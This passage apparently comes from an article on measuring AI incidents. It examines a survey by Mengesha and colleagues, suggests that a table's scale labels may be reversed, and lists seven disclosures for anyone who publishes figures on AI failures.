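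About 90% of respondents said that the project's aims, which included estimating how incidents change over time, were "needed" or "greatly needed". About 95% said they would use the results if they could trust them. This is good evidence of interest among specialists, but the respondents already worked on AI risk and were rating the researchers' own project. Only four respondents came from government, which is too few to show what policymakers want.

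Mengesha and colleagues write that survey respondents found it particularly hard to know which risks were increasing, but their table of answers labels 5 as "very easy". On that scale, 23 of the 44 respondents chose one of the two easier options and only 13 chose one of the two harder ones. The labels may be reversed. If they are correct, the survey gives less support to the claim that people struggle to follow trends.

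People might still use better figures selectively. Civil society groups also said in the consultations that evidence of increasing harm would make their advocacy much more persuasive, which gives them a reason to prefer a rising count to a falling rate. Companies have a reason to prefer the falling rate.

Respondents said they would trust results with a transparent method, clear rules for inclusion, an admission of gaps and biases, and consistency over time. Anyone who publishes a figure on AI failures should therefore state:

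1. What counts as a failure, including the least serious case that qualifies and whether allegations and near misses count.
2. What adds one to the total, and how duplicates were removed.
3. The period covered, and the date on which the count was taken.
4. Where the cases came from, and which ones the source is likely to miss.
5. The denominator, or that none is available.
6. Any change in the rules or methods during the period, with the count under both versions if possible.
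7. Who produced the figure, and what they stand to gain from it.
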